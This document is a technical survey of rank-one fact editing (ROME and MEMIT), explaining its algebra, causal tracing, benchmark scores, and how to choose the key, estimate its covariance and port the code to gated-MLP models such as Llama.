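# Rank-one fact editing beyond GPT: Llama-type models, Mamba and mixture-of-experts models

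## How rank-one editing works in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and what it assumes

Model editing changes what a trained language model states about a fact by altering a few of its weights directly, without training it again. This can be useful when a fact changes, such as when a company gets a new chief executive, because retraining a large model is expensive. Editing can also test claims about where a model stores a fact, since anyone who knows the location should be able to change the fact there. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) began as such a test. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and also tried it on GPT-J, which has 6 billion. ROME inserts one fact by adding a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector, to one of the model's weight matrices.

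Many newer models differ from GPT-2 in the parts that ROME works on, so this section explains each step of the method and what that step assumes.

### The matrix that ROME edits

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector along for each of them. This running hidden state is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

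h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the state of one token after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which fetches information from earlier tokens and never from later ones. The term m(l) comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. In GPT-2 the MLP has two matrices:

k = σ(W_in γ(h(l−1) + a(l))), m(l) = W_down k

The function γ normalises the input, and σ is a fixed nonlinearity applied to each entry. The first matrix widens the vector, from 1,600 to 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL. The second matrix, the down-projection, returns it to the width of the residual stream. GPT-J computes attention and MLP in parallel, so its MLP input does not include a(l), but ROME works the same way there.

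ROME edits W_down. It relies on an idea that dates back to 1970s work on associative memories, that any matrix W can store key-value pairs by mapping a key k to the value Wk. On this view, the wide inner vector of the MLP is the key that identifies a subject, and W_down maps it to a value containing the things the model associates with that subject. This view does not require a single fact to have its own neuron.

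### Choosing the layer by causal tracing

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and ROME changes one of them. To find out which ones matter, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt whose answer it knows, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The clean run gives the right answer o, "Seattle", some probability P(o), and the experimenter saves all hidden states along the way. In the corrupted run, random noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings garbles the subject's name at the input, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run keeps the noise but puts back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and lets the model compute on from there. The indirect effect of that state is the part of the lost probability that returns:

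indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a state helped most at two sites. The late site, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, was expected because the model is about to output its answer there. The early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, was the new finding. Restoring a single state there raised the probability by up to 8.7 percentage points on average, with the peak at layer 15.

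The experimenters then tested whether the effect at the early site came from the MLP or from attention. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. MLP outputs then recovered 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Because each measurement covers ten layers, the peak is less precise than a single-layer result would be. They also restored hidden states while keeping the MLPs at the subject token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, but it still worked when attention was frozen instead. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs add facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Traces of GPT-J looked much the same, except that attention in the very first layers mattered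 more.

For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) call it layer 17 in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, probably because they count from zero. For GPT-J, ROME's published code edits layer 5, according to Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. To check the tracing, Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at many layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL, and edits carried over to paraphrases best at the last subject token around the 18th layer. Researchers dispute whether tracing picks the best layer in general.

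### The key, the value and the update

Suppose the new fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris. The key is the vector that enters W_down at the last token of "Space Needle". It varies somewhat with whatever text stands before the name, so ROME puts short random prefixes xⱼ in front of the subject s and averages:

k = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

The main text of the ROME paper describes using 50 prefixes of two to ten tokens, while its appendix describes using 20, half five tokens long and half ten. The exact number seems to matter little. Removing the prefixes entirely lowered the overall score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1, but adding more or longer prefixes barely changed the score.

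The value v* takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris" at layer 18. ROME searches for it by gradient descent. It leaves all weights alone, overwrites the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, and adjusts z to minimise

(1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + λ · KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

The first term is small when the model, given the prompt p, predicts the new object o* ("Paris"). The second compares the model's predictions with and without the replacement on a prompt p′ of the form "Space Needle is a", and λ sets its weight. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so when a sentence opens with the subject, the key at "Needle" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the city, the height or the architect. The new value therefore affects predictions about all of these, and optimizing it only for "Paris"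 could easily damage the others. The second term is meant to prevent this, but it sometimes fails. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the racing game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL once described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

With k and v* in hand, the edit itself is one line of algebra. Writing W for W_down,

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the key covariance, the uncentred second moment of keys over ordinary text. ROME estimates it once per model from 100,000 key vectors, taken at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Only the shape of C matters: multiply it by any constant, and the constant cancels.

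The formula solves a least-squares problem with one exact constraint. In the version of Gupta and colleagues, it minimises

‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² subject to Ŵk = v*

where the columns of K₀ are the keys whose outputs should stay as they were. The constraint fixes the new fact exactly, and the minimisation keeps the total change to all other outputs as small as the constraint allows. A Lagrange multiplier Λ turns this into (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, with C = K₀K₀ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Putting that into Ŵk = v* gives Λ = (v* − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the formula is complete. Meng and colleagues derived it under the stronger premise that training had already made W the best least-squares fit to its stored pairs, but the premise turns out to be unnecessary.

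It helps to see what happens to some other key k′. Its output moves by

(v* − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every disturbance thus points in the same direction, towards the new fact, and its size depends on how much k′ overlaps with k after C⁻¹ has down-weighted the directions that are common in ordinary text. A similar subject with a similar key, such as another landmark in Seattle, is most likely to be disturbed. The objective measures disturbance only at the output of one matrix, not in the model's final predictions.

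MEMIT, the successor to ROME that Meng and colleagues presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. It replaces ROME's exact constraint with minimising the squared error on old and new pairs together. With the new keys as columns of K₁ and the new values as columns of M₁, the change to W is (M₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how strongly the old pairs count (15,000 for GPT-J). For a single fact, this is ROME's update shrunk by the factor q/(1+q), with q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It finds a target for the residual stream at the last of these layers, then edits them from lowest to highest, recomputing the keys and closing an equal part of the remaining gap at each. Gupta and colleagues separated the squared-error objective from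 the spreading over layers and found that, for one fact and one layer, ROME and MEMIT reach the same overall score on GPT-J, 92.34.

### Test sets, measures and the original scores

An edit should work on the prompt that defined it (efficacy) and on paraphrases of that prompt (generalization), without changing answers about similar subjects (specificity). The two most widely used test sets measure these properties differently.

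zsRE consists of question-answer pairs. Success on it means that the desired answer is the model's single most probable one, for the edited question and for a paraphrase. Its specificity is accuracy on an unrelated fact drawn at random, which makes for a blunt test, since the damage from an edit is most likely among its neighbours. On 10,000 records, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports 99.8% efficacy, 88.1% on paraphrases and 24.2% specificity for ROME on GPT-2 XL. The last figure looks terrible but is exactly what the unedited model gets.

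Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder. Its 21,919 records each ask for a false statement, such as that the linebacker Percy Snow plays as a goaltender, and come with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbours, here other linebackers. The three measures compare two probabilities, that of the new object o* and that of the true one oᶜ:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which P(o*) > P(oᶜ) on the edited prompt.
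- Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Specificity is the share of neighbour prompts on which P(oᶜ) > P(o*).

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one low value reduces it sharply. CounterFact's efficacy measures only whether the new object has become more probable than the old one. If a model gives the new object, "goaltender", 2% and the old one, "linebacker", 1%, the edit passes even if the model would print something else. CounterFact percentages are therefore more generous than zsRE percentages, and the two are not directly comparable.

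The original results, for one edit at a time on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, are these (all in per cent except the score):

| Model | Edited layer | Score | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | none | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL after ROME | 18 | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | none | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
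| GPT-J after ROME | 5 | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

GPT-2 XL answers only 78.1% of the neighbour prompts correctly even before editing, so the edited models' scores are meaningful only next to the unedited rows. Measured that way, ROME lowers specificity by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and by 4.1 points in GPT-J. The lenient test overstates success only slightly on the edited prompt itself, where the new object ends up on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one in GPT-2 XL. On paraphrases the average lead is 62.7 points, a considerably weaker result than the 96.4% generalization score suggests.

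ROME's results were strong compared with the alternatives of 2022. Plain fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J reached 100% efficacy but only 10.3% specificity. Fine-tuning with a cap on the weight change kept specificity at 78.6%, but generalization fell to 47.9%. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from capped fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. ROME's scores held up when Gupta and colleagues tested a corrected version of the code on 1,000 facts, with 89.57 for GPT-2 XL and 92.34 for GPT-J.

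### Five assumptions

ROME's success on GPT-2 and GPT-J depends on five assumptions, some about algebra and some about how these models happen to recall facts.

1. *The edited matrix is linear, and its output is added to the residual stream.* The formula guarantees Ŵk = v* and nothing more. That is enough in GPT-2 and GPT-J because v* goes straight into the sum that later layers read, just as it did during the search for it. In a gated MLP the last matrix keeps this position, though a different computation produces its key.

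2. *One subject gives nearly one key in every context.* ROME stores the fact under an averaged key, and a later prompt finds it only if its own key lies close to that average. For some subjects it does not. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traces a serious failure to the original code, which mixed averaged keys with keys from the bare prompt in one update. Repeated edits to GPT-J then wrecked the model at some unpredictable point, and using either kind of key throughout retained far more of the edit performance. The formula suggests how such a thing can happen: kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive, but with two different keys in its place the denominator can come close to zero and the update becomes enormous. Consistent keys do not make the problem go away entirely. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) looked at the subjects that had caused collapse and found that their bare keys differ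 strongly from their averaged ones, so that an edit stored under the average failed on the bare prompt. Adding one of the random prefixes at test time brought efficacy in GPT-2 XL to 100% on these cases, but generalization reached only 16.88%, against 41.88% on the remaining facts.

3. *The key covariance can be estimated and inverted.* For GPT-2 XL, C is a 6,400 by 6,400 matrix, and Gupta and colleagues point out that it has an inverse as soon as the sample contains 6,400 linearly independent keys. A sample of 100,000 leaves plenty of room. A good estimate is a stricter demand than an invertible one, however, because C⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions in which ordinary keys vary least, and a sample says least about those.

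4. *Recall is concentrated in middle-layer MLPs that tracing can find.* The averages support this for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and so do the MEMIT experiments on GPT-J, in which Meng and colleagues got considerably worse results from editing late MLPs or attention modules. Single facts can deviate. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric the word "Electric" hardly mattered.

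5. *Every token passes through the same matrix, and the edit leaves later computation intact for other inputs.* The first half is simply true of GPT-2 and GPT-J, where each layer has one W_down and every token uses it: the edit is always in the path of the subject, and the covariance describes everything else that comes through. The second half is a hope that small changes at one matrix stay small downstream. For a single edit the specificity scores mostly bear it out. For many edits in a row they do not. Meng and colleagues found that ROME on GPT-J held up to about 10 successive CounterFact edits and was declining by 32. After 10,000, efficacy, generalization and specificity all stood within half a point of 50%, about what tossing a coin between the two objects would give. On zsRE, where the right answer has to come out on top, specificity after as many edits was 0.9%, down from 27.0% in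 the unedited model.

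## Which vector is the key in a gated MLP

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* takes as the key "the value after the non-linearity inside the MLP". Only one vector in GPT-2 fits that description. Llama, Mistral and Qwen have a gated MLP, which multiplies the nonlinearity's output by another vector before the down-projection. Following the description literally in these models would therefore give the wrong key.

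### Four candidates

Gated MLPs in transformers go back to a 2020 proposal by Noam Shazeer. As *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, his design replaces the first matrix and its activation function with two matrices, whose outputs the model multiplies entry by entry. The most common version, SwiGLU, computes

g = SiLU(W_gate x)

u = W_up x

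k = g ⊙ u

m = W_down k

Here x is the normalised input of the MLP, m is its output, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. W_gate and W_up both widen x, and W_down is the down-projection, as before. *GLU Attention Improve Transformer* (2025) defines SiLU as a number z times its own sigmoid, or z/(1 + e^(−z)). This is nearly z for large positive z and nearly zero for very negative z, with a minimum of about −0.278 near z = −1.28.

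*Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as representative SwiGLU models. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-2 uses GELU instead of SiLU. This changes some numbers below but not the reasoning.

Four vectors could in principle be the key: the gate activation g, the up-branch output u, their product k and the MLP input x.

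### Why the product works

ROME needs one fixed matrix that maps every key to its value. If g were the key, the matrix from g to the output m would be W_down diag(u), where diag(u) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of u. This matrix changes from token to token because u does. For example, two tokens with the same g and opposite u get opposite outputs, which no fixed matrix could produce from g alone. The same argument with g and u swapped rules out u as the key.

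The input x also fails as the key of a linear memory, because the whole gated MLP is not linear in x. For small z, SiLU(z) is close to z/2, so each entry of k is about half the product of two linear functions of x. *Dead Directions* (2026) derives this quadratic behaviour for a SwiGLU block. Changing the sign of x would flip the sign of a linear map's output, but it leaves this product unchanged.

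When the key k is the product vector, m = W_down k holds exactly for every token. The derivation of ROME's formula relies on nothing else about keys, including how the model produces them, so the formula applies to W_down unchanged. The matrix C is now the second moment of product vectors. The search for v* is also unchanged because it overwrites only the MLP's output m.

Published adaptations use the product of the two branches as the key. *EVA* (2026), a method that edits models to resist jailbreak prompts, defines the key this way and bases its edit on the linear map from key to value. *MuEdit* (2026) also takes the key from the gated transformation and keeps the output mapping as in a two-matrix MLP. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same product for ordinary gated MLPs and for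 the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, each of which has its own key.

*DOW-KE* (2026) gives the most general definition of the key, as the output of whatever feature map comes before the down-projection. This definition would still apply if the MLP had a third branch or a different activation function, and it covers Mamba, which also multiplies two branches before its last matrix. Choosing to edit the down-projection is easy to justify but was not obvious to everyone who read the code. A GitHub user signing as Wenyue asked why the Llama version of FastEdit, an editing tool, changes that matrix and not the gate or up matrix.

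### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no real model. Suppose that the MLP has two inner channels and that, at the last token of the subject,

W_gate x = (2, −1), W_up x = (1, 3)

SiLU(2) is 1.762 and SiLU(−1) is −0.269, so the gate activation is g = (1.762, −0.269) and the product is k = (1.762, −0.807). Let W_down and C both be the identity matrix. The MLP returns k before the edit. The edit should make it return v* = (0, 1).

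With the product as key, the gap to close is v* − k = (−1.762, 1.807), and kᵀk is 3.754. ROME's formula gives the new matrix

Ŵ = [0.173, 0.379; 0.848, 0.612]

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying it by k gives 0.173 · 1.762 − 0.379 · 0.807 = 0 in the first entry and 0.848 · 1.762 − 0.612 · 0.807 = 1 in the second, which is v*.

Now suppose that someone computes the update with g or u as the key. The model still feeds the product into W_down when it runs, because the edit changes only the matrix. These are the outputs:

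| Vector used as key | Its entries | Output of the edited MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Product k | (1.762, −0.807) | (0, 1) |
| Gate activation g | (1.762, −0.269) | (−0.08, 0.52) |
| Up-branch output u | (1, 3) | (1.83, −0.68) |

The gate activation gets about three quarters of the way in the second entry, from −0.807 to 0.52 where it should reach 1. Its update would be exact if g arrived at the matrix, but k arrives, and the output becomes

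Wk + (v* − Wg) · (gᵀk)/(gᵀg)

Both the gap and the scale are wrong here. The scale is only 4.6% too large, and the gap happens to be right in the first entry because the up branch is 1 there and leaves g unchanged. The up-branch key does far worse. Since u and k are nearly at right angles, an edit stored under u barely changes the output for k, which stays close to its original value of (1.762, −0.807).

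A wrong key of this kind raises no error, because all three vectors have the right length for W_down, but the edit turns out weak or misdirected. Using the input x as the key does raise an error, because x is shorter than the inner vector and does not fit W_down.

### Editing the up matrix

A fact could also go into W_up or W_gate, and both of these matrices do have x as their key. Take W_up first, with W_gate left alone. For the subject's token the gate activation g is then a constant, and the output

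m = W_down diag(g) W_up x

is linear in W_up. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* relies on the same property: with the gating term held fixed, a gated MLP is linear for a given input. ROME's formula could thus write a new up-branch output u* into W_up under the key x. The trouble is in finding u*.

The vector u* must satisfy W_down(g ⊙ u*) = v*. Because W_down has more columns than rows, infinitely many inner vectors g ⊙ u* produce the same v*, and v* gives no basis for choosing among them. For example, if W_down = [1, 1] and the desired output is 1, the inner vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all produce it.

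Choosing the smallest change to u would settle the matter, but which change is smallest depends on how the weights happen to be scaled. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the symmetry responsible. If we multiply one channel's up weights by some number c and divide the matching weights in W_down by c, the model's output stays the same for every input. After this rescaling, a different change to u may be the smallest. Two models that behave identically could therefore behave differently after the same editing procedure.

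ROME's edit of W_down does not have this defect. Rescaling a channel by c multiplies one entry of the key by c, along with the matching row and column of C. These factors combine in C⁻¹k to divide the edit's column for that channel by c. The same column of W_down is also divided by c, so the edited models still behave identically. This no longer holds if C is replaced by the identity, as in the worked example, or if the method also penalises the size of the weight change, as Maksimov and colleagues do in their least-squares objective.

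Editing W_up also weakens ROME's protection of other facts. The least-squares objective keeps other tokens' up-branch outputs close to their original values, but the model multiplies those outputs by each token's own gate activation before using them. A small change to u can therefore matter a great deal where the gate activation is large and not at all where it is zero. An edit to W_down disturbs all other outputs along a single direction, while the direction of the disturbance from an edit to W_up varies with the gate activations.

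In the worked example, returning (0, 1) with the gate activation fixed at (1.762, −0.269) would require the up branch to produce (0, −3.72) instead of (1, 3). The second gate activation is small and negative, so the up branch needs a large negative value there. A real W_down offers other channels, but a method that picks its inner target without accounting for the gates can easily require enormous changes.

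### Editing the gate matrix

An edit to W_gate also requires inverting SiLU. With u fixed, the method must find a gate activation g* such that W_down(g* ⊙ u) = v*, and then gate inputs z* such that SiLU(z*) = g*. In the worked example, this succeeds for v* = (0, 1), with g* = (0, 0.333) and z* = (0, 0.53).

This fails for v* = (0, −1), because the second gate activation would have to be −0.333 and SiLU's minimum is about −0.278. Even when a solution exists, it may not be unique, since SiLU takes every value between −0.278 and 0 twice. For example, it equals −0.2 at about −0.55 and at about −2.40. Again, a model with thousands of channels leaves some room, because other channels could make up for one that hits its limit. But finding such a combination requires a constrained search, and ROME is attractive because it needs only one line of algebra once it has v*.

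### Methods that edit these matrices anyway

W_up and W_gate can still be edited with gradient-based methods, which need no exact inner target and have edited the input side of MLPs for years. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to turn gradients into weight changes, and used it to edit both MLP matrices in the last three blocks of GPT-style models. Editing the attention matrices of the same blocks generally gave worse results.

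The closest relative of ROME on the gate and up matrices is UltraEdit. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, edit W_gate and W_up in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, W_down in Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and the corresponding output matrix in GPT-J. Their method solves a regularised least-squares problem in closed form,

ΔW = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

where each row of H is the input to the edited matrix for one fact, here at the position of the answer and not of the subject. The matching row of V is a scaled gradient, which gives the direction in which the output of that matrix should move to make the answer more likely. (ΔW is laid out for row vectors, so it is the transpose of the changes in ROME's notation.) UltraEdit avoids the two problems above in this way. The gradient has already passed backwards through W_down and SiLU, so the method neither chooses among the many inner targets nor inverts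 SiLU. In exchange it gives up the guarantee that the edited layer returns v*. A gradient describes the effect of a small step, and the step size comes from a tuned constant and the size of the input.

After 20,000 zsRE edits to its gate and up matrices, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 90.1% of the edited questions and 87.4% of the paraphrases. Mistral-7B, with W_down edited, reached 85.3% and 80.8%. On the larger test set that Gu and colleagues built, efficacy after 20,000 edits was 85.7% for Llama, 83.7% for Mistral and 79.0% for Qwen2.5, whose gate and up matrices were also edited. Because the models differ in much besides the edited matrix, these scores don't show which matrix is better to edit.

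Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison using plain fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They trained one part of a model at a time on 1,000 zsRE facts, in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In every layer they tried the up-projection, the down-projection, the full MLP, the attention module and the entire layer (160 runs for Llama's 32 layers). Almost every location reached near-perfect success on the edited questions, and the down-projection was the most stable across layers. Training a full MLP or an entire layer generalized better to paraphrases than training the up- or down-projection alone, but did more harm to the model's general abilities.

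These experiments used gradient descent over many facts, so they provide little evidence about rank-one edits. They weaken one possible argument for editing W_down, that edits succeed there because the matrix stores the facts. If training works almost anywhere, success at one matrix is poor evidence of where the model stores its facts. For ROME, the case for W_down is algebraic, because W_down is a linear map from a well-defined key to a well-defined value.

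### What the key's entries mean

Liu and colleagues write the output of a gated MLP as a weighted sum,

m = Σᵢ kᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is the i-th column of W_down and kᵢ = SiLU(w_gate,i · x) · (w_up,i · x). The same sum describes GPT-2, but its weights come from GELU, which never goes below about −0.17. A GPT-2 channel can add its column to the residual stream and can hardly subtract it. In a gated MLP the up branch supplies a sign, so the same channel can do either. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) list this in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* among the basic properties of gated neurons: an open gate gives a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, depending on the up branch.

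The product is large only when the gate value and the up-branch output are both of reasonable size, and it is zero if either is zero. For slightly negative gate inputs, SiLU returns a small negative number, which reverses the sign of the up branch. In the second channel of the worked example, the gate input is −1, yet the channel contributes −0.807, nearly half the magnitude of the contribution from the first channel, whose gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in real models where such weakly negative values matter, so treating SiLU as an on/off switch would lose part of the key.

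They also examined the weights of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In many neurons, the gate and up weights are nearly at right angles, so the two branches respond to different directions in the input. In the examples they studied, both directions often seemed to represent the same concept. They call this double checking, because the neuron responds strongly only when two separate signals agree. Keys built from such neurons might separate subjects more cleanly than GPT-2's keys do, but this evidence comes from weights and individual examples, not from edits.

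Multiplying the two branches can also make keys more sensitive to context. If preceding text makes both branch inputs of an open channel 10% larger, that channel's entry in the key grows by roughly 20%, compared with roughly 10% in GPT-2. ROME stores a fact under an averaged key, so larger variation between contexts could hurt the edit. Measurements are needed to show whether keys vary more at the last subject token.

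Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that low entries carry information as well as high ones. They gave Llama, Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions with each candidate answer in turn, and recorded single entries of k at the last token. Most entries did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a small minority were reliably highest for the right answer, and others were reliably lowest for it. They found no obvious connection between truthfulness and the words that the best columns promote, and they suggest that gating may make single columns harder to interpret than in GPT-2. ROME does not need any single entry to have a meaning, because it treats the key as a whole vector.

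### From GPT code to Llama code

Moving a ROME implementation from GPT to Llama requires a few changes outside the algebra. The table shows them for the widely used Transformers library. Braces stand for the layer number.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-J | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited module | transformer.h.{}.mlp.c_proj | transformer.h.{}.mlp.fc_out | model.layers.{}.mlp.down_proj |
| Layout of stored weights | input × output | output × input | output × input |
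| Bias in the MLP | yes | yes | no |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Attention and MLP | one after the other | in parallel | one after the other |

The module name goes into a settings file. For GPT-2 medium, for example, the tutorial *Editing Models Using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) Technique* uses the c_proj path above. ROME's code records the input of the named module, and in Llama the input of down_proj is the product k, so the adaptation is almost automatic. Lloyd points out in an online comment that this is partly luck. No submodule of Llama's MLP outputs the product, so ROME can read it only because the programmers happened to make the down-projection a separate module. A method that had to overwrite the product would be harder to adapt, but ROME overwrites only the output of the whole MLP.

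Some implementations store W_gate and W_up as one stacked matrix, often named gate_up_proj, and split its output into halves. This doesn't change how W_down is edited, because the input of the down-projection is still the product. Editing W_up alone requires knowing which half is which, and conventions differ. For instance, the formula in *GLU Attention Improve Transformer* applies SiLU to the second half.

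The code must add either the rank-one matrix or its transpose, depending on how the weights are laid out. Notation also varies between papers. *Same Function, Different Gradients* puts row vectors to the left of the weight matrix, so a channel's output weights are a row of W_down in that paper but a column in the formulas used here. Mixing up the two layouts usually causes an immediate error because W_down is not square.

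Code written for Llama must account for biases when it runs on GPT-2. GPT-2's down-projection adds a constant vector b, so the edit has to make up the difference v* − (Wk + b). Comparing v* with the module's full output gives the correct difference in both models. If the code instead compares v* with only the product of the weight matrix and the key, Wk, the result is correct in Llama but off by b in GPT-2.

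RMSNorm divides its input by the root mean square of the entries and, unlike LayerNorm, does not subtract their mean first. This normalization happens before the two branches, so it affects which key a subject gets but not how ROME uses that key.

The order of attention and MLP also affects only the key. Llama runs attention before the MLP, as GPT-2 does, while GPT-J runs them in parallel. A Llama key therefore depends on the attention output of its own layer, which gives the text before the subject one more way to influence the key.

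## Estimating keys and their covariance in Llama-type models

In a Llama-type model, ROME uses the product of the two branches as the key. Before editing, it must estimate the subject's key, averaged over contexts, and the matrix C, which describes the keys of ordinary text.

### The last subject token and the start token

ROME averages the key at the subject's last token over random prefixes, as it does for GPT-2. The tokenizer differs in how it splits the text and in what it adds at the start.

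*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Slovenia, which Llama-2-7B splits into "Sloven" and "ia". The key for the country therefore comes from "ia", which could end many names. It identifies Slovenia only because attention has already brought in information from "Sloven".

The tokenizers of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral also put a special start token in front of every text, which shifts all positions by one. Some programs find the last subject token by tokenizing the prefix and the subject separately and adding the lengths. If they count a start token for each piece, they will read the key from the wrong token without raising an error.

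In Llama-type models, the start token also keeps a subject at the beginning of a prompt out of the first position, where a token can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* reports that in the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens lie on average 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. Different words therefore get nearly the same key when they open the text. Qwen2's tokenizer adds no start token by default, so edits to Qwen2 need the same care as edits to GPT-2.

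### What C costs

C has one row and one column for every entry of the key. Its size therefore depends on the inner width of the MLP and not on the number of parameters in the model:

| Model | Inner width | C in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 164 MB |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 1.07 GB |
| Llama-2-7B | 11,008 | 485 MB |
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 822 MB |

GPT-J and Llama-2-7B both have residual streams of width 4,096. GPT-J's MLP is four times that width, while Llama-2's is only about 2.7 times, because a gated MLP has three matrices and its designers narrowed it to keep the parameter count down. Llama-2's C is therefore less than half the size of GPT-J's. The arithmetic needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so Llama-2-7B needs about 30% as much as GPT-J, and Llama-3-8B about 67%. This matters most for MEMIT, which has to invert a new matrix for every batch.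 When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J with the target values already computed, inversion was the most computationally demanding step.

The time it takes to collect the keys is a bigger obstacle than storage. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original procedure uses about 44 million tokens per edited layer. On one 48 GB graphics card this took 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL, 6 for GPT-J and 8 for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2 took longest even though its C is smaller than GPT-J's, so most of the time probably goes into running the model on text.

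The figure of 44 million seems inconsistent with the 100,000 key vectors in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The 100,000 is probably a number of texts in the code but a number of vectors in the paper, since 100,000 texts of 440 tokens each would give 44 million.

### How many keys are enough

An invertible C needs at least as many independent keys as the key has entries. Gupta and colleagues tested how far above this minimum one has to go, using EMMET, a version of ROME that can insert several facts at once and is equivalent to ROME for a single fact. These are the specificity scores on CounterFact for 1,000 single edits, in per cent:

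| Keys used to estimate C | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × inner width | 49.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 2 × inner width | 63.6 | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| 3 × inner width | 64.9 | 75.2 | 52.0 |
| 4 × inner width | 65.0 | 74.7 | 54.4 |
| 10 × inner width | 66.6 | 76.6 | 56.7 |
| About 44 million | 65.6 | 77.6 | 59.0 |

At the minimum sample size, efficacy and generalization also fell to about 50% in all three models, because a sample this small misses some directions almost completely. If the sample has a hundredth of the true variance in some direction, C⁻¹ gives that direction a hundred times too much weight. The edit then writes along a direction that other text uses as if it were unused.

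Twice the minimum number of tokens restored efficacy to at least 99.8% in every model, but specificity was still 9.5 points below the full estimate in Llama-2-7B, compared with 5.8 points in GPT-J and 2.0 in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues describe EMMET on Llama-2 as already within 95% of full performance at this point, but their overall scores for single edits, 74.42 and 80.75, give 92%. They recommend ten times the width, about 110,000 tokens for Llama-2-7B, or 0.25% of the original number. They did not test whether a sample this small is enough for many edits in a row.

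The matrix for Llama-2-7B sometimes had no inverse when MEMIT was run with small batches and the sample was small. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's keys are highly correlated, so that a new token often adds no new direction. Adding a small regularisation term made the matrix invertible.

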